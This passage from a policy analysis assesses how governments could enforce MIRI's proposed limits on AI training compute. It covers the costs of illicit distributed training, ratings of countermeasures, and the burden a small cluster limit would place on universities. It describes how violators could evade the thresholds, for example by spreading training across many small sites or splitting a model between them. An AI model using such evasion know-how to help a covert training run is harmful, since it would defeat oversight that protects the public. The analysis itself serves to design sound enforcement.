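The lowest of these figures is the best supported, because 10²⁴ FLOP is only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The other two depend on long extrapolations. Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency estimates to experiments on models of up to 16 billion weights, with up to 16 copies training at once. He then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the results above 10²⁶ FLOP particularly uncertain.

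A run can also pass a legal threshold without producing the kind of model the threshold was meant to prevent. Small sites can't hold very large models, so a violator would tend to train a model too small to make good use of the computation. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would yield a model no better than one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a normal data center. His estimate relies on a formula fitted to smaller runs, and he warns that it could be too high or too low.

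Several assumptions favor the violator. The simulation assumes unlimited good training data, though a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. It also assumes that violators can train for about two years without being caught, although Rahman says that six months would be enough to pass the thresholds. The prices cover only hardware, not staff, buildings or electricity. On the other hand, Rahman originally assumed that sites could compress their updates only 16-fold. Covenant-72B compressed its updates much more, and further advances would also help violators.

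### Rating the countermeasures

The MIRI draft already bans joint training by unregistered sites, so enforcers have to find it. Rahman rates six ways to find such training or make it harder. The ratings are his own judgments, since nobody has tried any of these measures against a real network of this kind.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
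|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

No measure rates above medium against a state. Rahman expects a combination of them to restore governments' ability to monitor training, but says no single measure would defeat a determined state.

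### Whistleblowers

Spreading a run over many places takes more people than running one data center, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site. Each of them might report it. If n people each have a chance p of doing so, and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the project, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent for a team of ten, 63 percent for a team of 100, and over 99 percent for a team of 500. Real teams are less likely to leak than this suggests, because their members may share a cause or fear the same employer, and a technician who installs two servers may not know what they are for.

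Whistleblowing works best against the largest runs, because they involve the most people. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI expected an illegal network to need tens of thousands of sites and thought its owner could never be sure that everyone would stay silent. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, refers to hundreds or thousands of sites for the most advanced models. But a run just over MIRI's cap would need $1.6 million of hardware, which a handful of trusted people could look after.

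Rewards might persuade some people to report violations. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for illegal chip exports. According to Mangalorean, informants would receive the same 10 to 30 percent share of the fines collected, and employers could not dismiss or harass them. The Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security 120 days to open a secure reporting site and require it to begin investigating any credible report within 60 days.

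The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The full House had not voted on either bill by late June.

Even if it becomes law, the act will not reward someone who reports illegal training. An engineer who discovered an unregistered cluster in Ohio, built from chips that never left the country, would have no export violation to report. Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. Such a program should probably calculate rewards differently. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* explains that the House bill, as introduced, pays only when the fine exceeds $1 million. A small group that had spent all its money on chips might be unable to pay that much, even though its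 training run could be what the treaty was meant to stop. A fixed reward, or a share of the value of the seized chips, would avoid this.

Rewards are much weaker against a government, which can imprison informants and threaten their families. A foreign law against retaliation does not protect anyone inside that government's territory. The House bill at least lets people without US citizenship claim rewards, which could attract informants who manage to leave.

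### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that inspectors suspect. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 a year. But those visits were to declared bases, so they resemble monitoring licensed data centers more than searching for hidden chips. The right to demand inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, but no country is known to have used it, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a true one might be hard to prove.

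Inspectors might make as few as 18 visits a year, and random visits are a poor way to find a few violators among thousands of small owners. A suspicious purchase or a tip from an employee would greatly improve the odds, so inspections depend on the other measures to supply good leads.

Reaching a site may not be enough either, since each one looks lawful by itself and its owner could deny any connection to the others. Inspectors would need the authority to examine the software, stored models and connection records on running machines. One site could then expose many others, because each has to exchange updates with the rest of the network.

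Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at once. The newest training methods tolerate the loss of individual sites, and training of Covenant-72B continued as participants joined and left, so closing sites one at a time might barely slow a run. A coordinated raid also gives the owner less time to erase evidence. Within one country, police could carry it out under ordinary search warrants. Between countries, the government under suspicion can delay or refuse access, though a refusal would be a warning to the other governments.

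### Procurement intelligence

Investigators can also look for chip purchases. Rahman does not rate this method in his comparison but considers it well suited to the problem, because a run spread over many sites needs more chips than a centralized one and therefore more spending. He thinks hardware purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars by a private group in a market economy would be easy to detect. Authorities could audit suspicious buyers much as they investigate people who split cash deposits, and compare chip purchases with property leases and payments to contractors.

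Journalists and prosecutors uncovered many of the deals to smuggle chips to China only after the chips had arrived, which is a reason for some caution. Late discovery would be more useful against a training run, because the chips would still have to run for months after they arrived. Even so, a $31 million purchase is much smaller than the largest of those deals, and a $1.6 million purchase is an ordinary order for a university or a medium-sized company.

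If a state ran the secret project, foreign intelligence services would investigate it. They can watch suppliers abroad and intercept shipments, but a country that makes its own chips, as China does, could supply the project without buying anything on the open market.

### The memory threshold

Rahman's fourth recommendation changes the definition of a cluster. The original MIRI draft measured clusters only by speed. But a site that trains alone between exchanges with other sites normally needs enough memory to hold the whole model. A site full of chips with a lot of memory for their speed could stay below 16 H100-equivalents and still train a much larger model than 16 H100s could hold.

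MIRI amended its definition in April 2026 to close this gap. A set of chips is now also covered if its total accelerator memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this cuts the size of the largest model an unregistered site can train by about 60 percent. A violator would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more. MIRI's summary had said that training the most advanced models this way would cost nearly twice as much, but the later paper's figure is more specific.

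An increase from $31 million to about $46 million would deter few people who were prepared to spend the first amount. The larger number of sites should matter more, since every extra site means more purchases to explain and more people who might talk. Violators could also divide the model among sites, as Macrocosmos did, so that no site needs a full copy. They would then have to send more data and accept slower training, so the threshold makes evasion harder without preventing it.

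The amendment would also do little to help enforce MIRI's own proposed cap. The hardware that Rahman priced for the $1.6 million run already fits within the memory threshold, so the amendment would not raise that run's cost.

Rahman considers the burden low because ordinary workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers have less memory than the threshold. The threshold would restrict owners of newer chips more. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the effective limit for its owners would fall from 16 chips to nine.

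The amended definition is also ambiguous because it says only "accelerator memory". MIRI and Rahman both explain the threshold in terms of high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind found in data center chips. That reading would exempt rendering farms that use graphics cards. But if the term included the memory on graphics cards, it would take only 14 of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, with 96 gigabytes each, to form a covered cluster, compared with 32 under the speed limit. The definition could then cover an animation studio by mistake. Naming the type of memory would prevent this.

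### Why Rahman rejects bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring

Slower internet connections would seriously hinder this kind of training. In Rahman's simulation, limiting every site to 10 Mbit/s instead of 100 raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. This effect is far larger than that of the memory threshold, and it is why he rates bandwidth caps as highly effective against private groups.

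A government can't tell in advance which connections belong to violators, so it would have to cap nearly everyone's. The average American home connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57, so a cap of 10 Mbit/s would slow it to a fraction of its present speed. If businesses or people who paid for faster service were exempt, violators could buy that service too, because it costs almost nothing compared with the chips at each site. A state could also give its own project whatever connections it needed.

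Monitoring traffic would not slow anyone down, but Rahman rates it very low against both kinds of violator. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see how much data a customer sends and where it goes but not what it contains. Low-communication training sends amounts of data within the range of ordinary household use. Any alarm sensitive enough to detect it would also flag huge numbers of people backing up photographs or making video calls, and providers would have to keep detailed records on all of them. Rahman says more research might find a workable method but expects violators to have the advantage.

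His objection applies mainly to the public internet. Cloud companies have far fewer customers to examine and could share data to detect training jobs that have been split up. But Kryś and colleagues warn that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to keep up with the training methods.

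## The burden on universities, small firms and individuals

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect almost no households, but it would apply to many university clusters, including some that astronomers and humanities scholars use. Nobody has counted the affected owners worldwide, but published inventories show what kinds of institution would exceed limits of 8, 16, 64 or 1,000 H100-equivalents, and they help in estimating what compliance would cost.

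### Who would cross each limit

At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, eight H100s cost $250,000, 16 cost $500,000, 64 cost $2 million and 1,000 cost $31 million. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, very few individuals own more than 16. No survey seems to confirm this, but the price makes it believable.

Most academics also work with far fewer chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 AI researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical project could use one to eight GPUs for a few days. One professor's college had no cluster, only a desktop with four gaming cards. In an earlier survey of natural language processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62 percent had access to fewer than eight GPUs and 6.6 percent to more than 100.

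These surveys measure what one person can use, whereas the MIRI draft counts every chip at a site. Universities often keep the chips of many research groups in one machine room. Shu, Chen and colleagues estimate in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) that about 70 percent of leading American research universities let groups buy servers for a central cluster. A professor who bought two of those servers would have chips in a covered cluster, though the university would presumably register it.

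Some institutions publish what computing hardware they own. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025) lists the GPUs at nine institutions in October 2024. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* covers national supercomputers and large company clusters up to October 2026. Separate documents describe smaller sites, such as Syracuse University's *Research Computing Updates*, *Hyperion* (2026) on the University of South Carolina's main cluster, and *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) on an Austrian cluster.

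Comparing these sites requires converting their older chips to H100-equivalents. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a machine at Paderborn University in Germany, gives 16-bit speeds of 312 trillion FLOP/s for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100, so an A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents. The older V100 counts as about 0.13.

| Site | AI chips | H100-equivalents by speed | Highest limit crossed |
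|---|---|---|---|
| American liberal arts college | 4 RTX 3090 gaming cards | Under 1 | None |
| University of Western Australia | 38 of several types | 12 at most | Possibly 8 |
| University of Sydney | 108 V100 | 14 | 8 |
| Graz, digital humanities | 12 H200 NVL, 8 others | 14 | 8 |
| Syracuse University | 16 H100 and other GPUs | Over 16 | 16 |
| University of South Carolina | 44 A100, 4 H100 | 18 | 16 |
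| University of Adelaide | 200 A100 | 63 | 16 |
| Paderborn University | 108 H100 | 108 | 64 |
| University of Melbourne | 408, mostly A100 | 167 | 64 |
| University of Florida | 1,120 A100 | 353 | 64 |
| CSIRO, Australia's science agency | 444 H100 | 444 | 64 |
| Perlmutter, United States | 7,168 A100 | 2,259 | 1,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 23,536 | 1,000 |

MIRI's current definition covers more clusters than a speed threshold alone would, because Scher and colleagues also apply a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as an H100, but is only a third as fast. Seventeen of these A100s exceed the memory threshold, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. Sydney's V100s are under the speed threshold but have at least 1,728 gigabytes of memory, and the H200s in Graz have 1,692.

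Of the nine institutions in the Australian sample, three certainly exceed 16 H100-equivalents by speed, and four others don't publish how many of each chip model they have. At least eight exceed the memory threshold if all accelerator memory counts and each institution keeps its chips together. None would exceed a limit of 1,000.

A limit of 1,000 would still affect more than AI companies and national supercomputers. The State of AI Report lists 1,016 of Nvidia's B300 chips at the drug company Eli Lilly and 4,032 GB300s at the trading firm Jane Street, and each of these chips is several times as fast as an H100.

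Much less is known about smaller owners. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found local clusters at 63 of 102 institutions, but it measured their size in ordinary processor cores, so it doesn't show how many AI chips they have. There seems to be no public count for small firms, animation studios or weather services. The earlier illustration gives 12,500 clusters of about 16 chips each, but it assumes that such clusters hold 1 percent of the world's chips.

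### Are ordinary users untouched?

MIRI claims only that its limit has little effect on hobbyists and consumers, which is probably right at present. The limit has more effect on people who use GPUs at work.

A campus cluster serves many departments. Syracuse University stops jobs on its 16 H100s after three days because so many people want them. The Australian clusters serve more than 6,000 researchers, and Kitaeff and colleagues report that chemists, astronomers and AI researchers all use the GPUs. The Graz cluster, whose users study texts and other cultural material, has seven more workstation cards on order, which would take it to about 17 H100-equivalents by speed.

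Physics and weather simulations get no automatic exemption. They often need 64-bit arithmetic, but the limit counts a chip's 16-bit speed whether or not the owner uses it. Many simulations run on ordinary processors, which the limit would probably not cover. The draft requires an operator to switch chips off if inspectors can't tell whether the site is obeying the rules. This would be a particular problem for a weather service that had moved to GPUs, because a forecast is of little use if it arrives a day late.

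Working remotely would slow down a covered animation studio whenever it had to move large files. Sending ten terabytes of scenes and textures over a 1 Gbit/s line takes 22 hours.

The cluster limit would least affect startups that rent chips from a large cloud company, since those chips are already at a site that would be licensed. But owning chips can be much cheaper than renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. A startup that had to sell its servers and rent instead could pay more than three times as much. If it could keep its servers and move them to a declared site, it would avoid most of that increase.

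The draft's training rules would also affect some people whose clusters are below the limit. Khandelwal and colleagues found that eight H100s could train Pythia-6.9B, an open language model from 2023, in 32 days. That run takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so a laboratory would need advance approval from inspectors even though its server is half the size of the cluster limit. Few academics do runs that large. Between 70 and 80 percent of those surveyed used GPUs for lighter work, such as adapting existing models or training small ones.

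### What compliance would cost

A newly covered owner would have to register the chips, help update the entry every 90 days, admit inspectors and seek approval for transfers. Under the draft, clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared facilities, so every covered Australian institution in the survey might have to give up its own machine room.

The nearest official estimate of the paperwork comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which expected its 2024 proposal to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or an average of at least 333 hours each. Those companies would have had to report on their largest models as well as their clusters. A university department with three servers might need only 20 hours a quarter, or 80 a year, but that is a guess. If 12,500 owners each spent 80 to 333 hours a year, the total would be 1 million to 4.2 million hours.

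The table shows the estimated first-year cost for a department with 24 H100s, worth about $750,000. The estimate assumes that staff time costs $100 an hour, the chips lose their value evenly over five years, and a data center charges $150 to $250 per kilowatt per month to house them.

| Cost | Quantity | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 80 to 333 hours | $8,000 to $33,000 |
| Idle chips during the move | One to four months | $12,500 to $50,000 |
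| Space and power at the new site | 34 kilowatts | $60,000 to $101,000 |
| Total | | $81,000 to $184,000 |

The total is 11 to 25 percent of the cost of the chips. Part of the hosting charge would replace what the university already pays for electricity and cooling, and a government might subsidize the rest. But the table leaves out transport, legal advice and the time researchers lose waiting to run experiments.

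This burden would be heaviest for institutions with few administrators. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) write that researchers at such places must already plan budgets and handle compliance themselves, often on top of heavy teaching. They argue that these researchers are short of time as well as money. A large university could give the new forms to its compliance office, but at a small college the professor who bought the servers might have to fill them out.

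The cost of keeping data confidential is harder to estimate. Shu and colleagues describe campus systems that hold medical records and restricted federal data under strict rules about who may see the data and where it may be stored. The University of Florida, for example, runs a separate secure environment for such data. Moving the chips could mean certifying a new site from scratch. Under the MIRI draft, some of the inspectors would be Chinese officials, whom American law might bar from seeing the data. Inspectors could check power use and network traffic without reading files, but the draft also lets them rerun declared jobs, which requires the data.

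Supporters point out that working on distant chips is already normal in cloud computing, which is a good answer for most campus users, who log in from their offices and never see the machines. It doesn't help researchers who study the hardware itself. Those in networking or computer architecture may need to rewire servers or replace their built-in software, and a declared facility could hardly let them, because such changes could also defeat the monitoring. Shu and colleagues note that even among other users, some departments insist on full administrative control of the servers they paid for.

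### Academic freedom and open research

University researchers can test claims that companies have little reason to check. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. People first credited much of its success to its training objective, but about three years later controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments require training models, so any rule that makes training slower or harder to arrange could delay corrections like this one.

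*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that university-only teams had become less common in the fields that need the most computation, and warns that this weakens outside scrutiny. A chip limit alone would make this worse, but combined with a training cap it would restrict companies far more than universities. Nobody could lawfully do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run at MIRI's ceiling would cost about a million dollars, which some universities could afford.

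The conflict over what to study is deeper. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* recommends public computing for research on safety and interpretability, which is the study of how models work inside. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the website of If Anyone Builds It that people who study existing models this way could learn enough to invent more efficient algorithms and get around the monitoring. They therefore want to ban some research as well as limit chips. The research ban would restrict an academic who works on AI algorithms far more than having to register a cluster would.

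Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, argued that thresholds based on computation could burden open-source developers and still miss capable models. This objection was weak against the 2024 proposal, which would have covered at most 15 companies, but it is much stronger against a limit of 16 chips. Shu and colleagues encourage universities to pool idle GPUs across campuses so that poorer institutions can train larger models. Under the MIRI draft, such a pool would be a covered cluster once its combined chips exceeded the limit, and the universities would have to declare every site to run it from their own buildings.

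### Privacy and civil liberties

Many opponents worry less about a limit on chips than about what enforcing it would lead to. If owners evade the limit, officials may ask for sales records, then for network logs, and then for software that controls what a computer may do. People who build powerful home servers from retired data center equipment have a more immediate concern. Chips that are too expensive for a household today may be cheap in ten years, and a fixed limit would then apply to home servers.

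Astral Codex Ten answers this kind of worry by comparing chips to controlled medicines. American factories and pharmacies that handle drugs such as Xanax must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and few people think the rules have created a police state. The author acknowledges that the rules cause a lot of irritation, including missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He guesses that Plan A would put chips around the 95th percentile of American industries for regulation and raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

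The comparison fits Plan A better than MIRI's limit. Plan A puts most of its duties on chipmakers, big buyers and data centers, which resemble drug factories and pharmacies. A philosophy department with three servers is more like a patient, who doesn't have to admit inspectors. The essay also notes that banks already check their customers' identities and that the government had adopted several chip controls with little protest. These examples show that some critics are inconsistent, but people who dislike the existing checks can reasonably oppose new ones.

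Some critics of AI regulation still prefer limits on hardware to the alternatives. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* considers them by far the most feasible restriction that would not override individual rights. It favors objective measures such as total FLOP because they treat large and small companies alike, and it objects mainly to the surveillance of engineers and researchers that restrictions on software would require. A government could answer that objection by adopting the chip limit without the research ban, but algorithms would then improve faster and the government would have to lower the limit sooner.

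If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that too high a limit could kill everyone, that danger outweighs almost any inconvenience to the owners of half a million dollars' worth of chips. But it doesn't justify rules that burden owners without making anyone safer, such as requiring a quarterly form that nobody checks or covering an old cluster that is too slow to train anything dangerous.

### Higher limits and lighter registration

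The simplest way to ease the burden is to raise the limit. If it counted only speed, a limit of 64 would exempt South Carolina and, narrowly, Adelaide. A limit of 1,000 would exempt most campuses, but an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach MIRI's training cap in under 12 days.

If the limit were 1,000 chips, the government would need a way to detect forbidden training runs themselves. Better detection of hidden chips would not be enough, because an owner could legally hold 1,000 chips and would have nothing to hide until the run began. Without a way to detect runs, the limit could enforce only a much higher training cap.

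Another option is a light registration tier. Owners of clusters a little above 16 would list their chips once a year and keep them where they are, and inspectors would visit at random. If each site gets an average of one visit a year and the timing is unpredictable, the chance of at least one visit during a run of d days is

1 − e^(−d/365)

| H100s at the site | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of a visit during the run |
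|---|---|---|
| 24 | 487 | 74% |
| 64 | 183 | 39% |
| 160 | 73 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 3% |

Light registration is therefore a reasonable substitute for moving the smallest covered clusters, but a poor one for clusters of 100 chips or more. The figures are also optimistic because they assume that an inspector who visits during a forbidden run will recognize it. Visiting 12,500 sites once a year would require about 50 inspections every working day.

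A law could also narrow the memory threshold by applying it only to clusters faster than eight H100-equivalents, which would exempt an owner of 17 to 25 of the larger A100s. Violators who spread training over many sites could then use such clusters to hold bigger models, but each cluster would contribute little computation.

### Research exemptions and shared clusters

Exempting universities altogether would remove most of the burden on research, but also much of the protection. At MIRI's assumed speed, CSIRO's 444 H100s could reach the training cap in 26 days and JUPITER in 12 hours. Universities also employ many of the people who would know how to train a model beyond the cap. A state that wanted to cheat could place its project in an exempt university.

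An exemption for particular uses would be safer. Inspectors could, for instance, let a physics group keep its cluster if the group's declared jobs matched the cluster's power use and network traffic. The group would still have to accept some monitoring, and it would lose the exemption if it began training large models. Enforcement would then depend on whether inspectors could distinguish a simulation from a disguised training run.

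Public shared clusters weaken enforcement the least, because inspectors can watch one big site more easily than 100 small ones. Allen and Taufer report that the ACCESS program in the United States has given researchers at more than 2,000 institutions time on national machines, and that a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource has supported about 900 research teams and educators. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and the center that will run the permanent version of the AI resource received its $35 million only in September 2026.

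Sharing these national machines has not yet given researchers equal access. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the leading research universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. If a chip limit closed small local clusters, researchers elsewhere would depend even more on the few committees that allocate time on the national machines. A government could reserve part of the capacity for these researchers and for the quick, small experiments that local clusters now handle.

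Several universities, including Harvard and MIT, jointly own a data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Shu and colleagues report that each university keeps its own section and lends out idle servers. Under a similar arrangement, a university could move its chips into a declared building and still decide who used them. The building would carry the same breakout risk as any other large licensed site.
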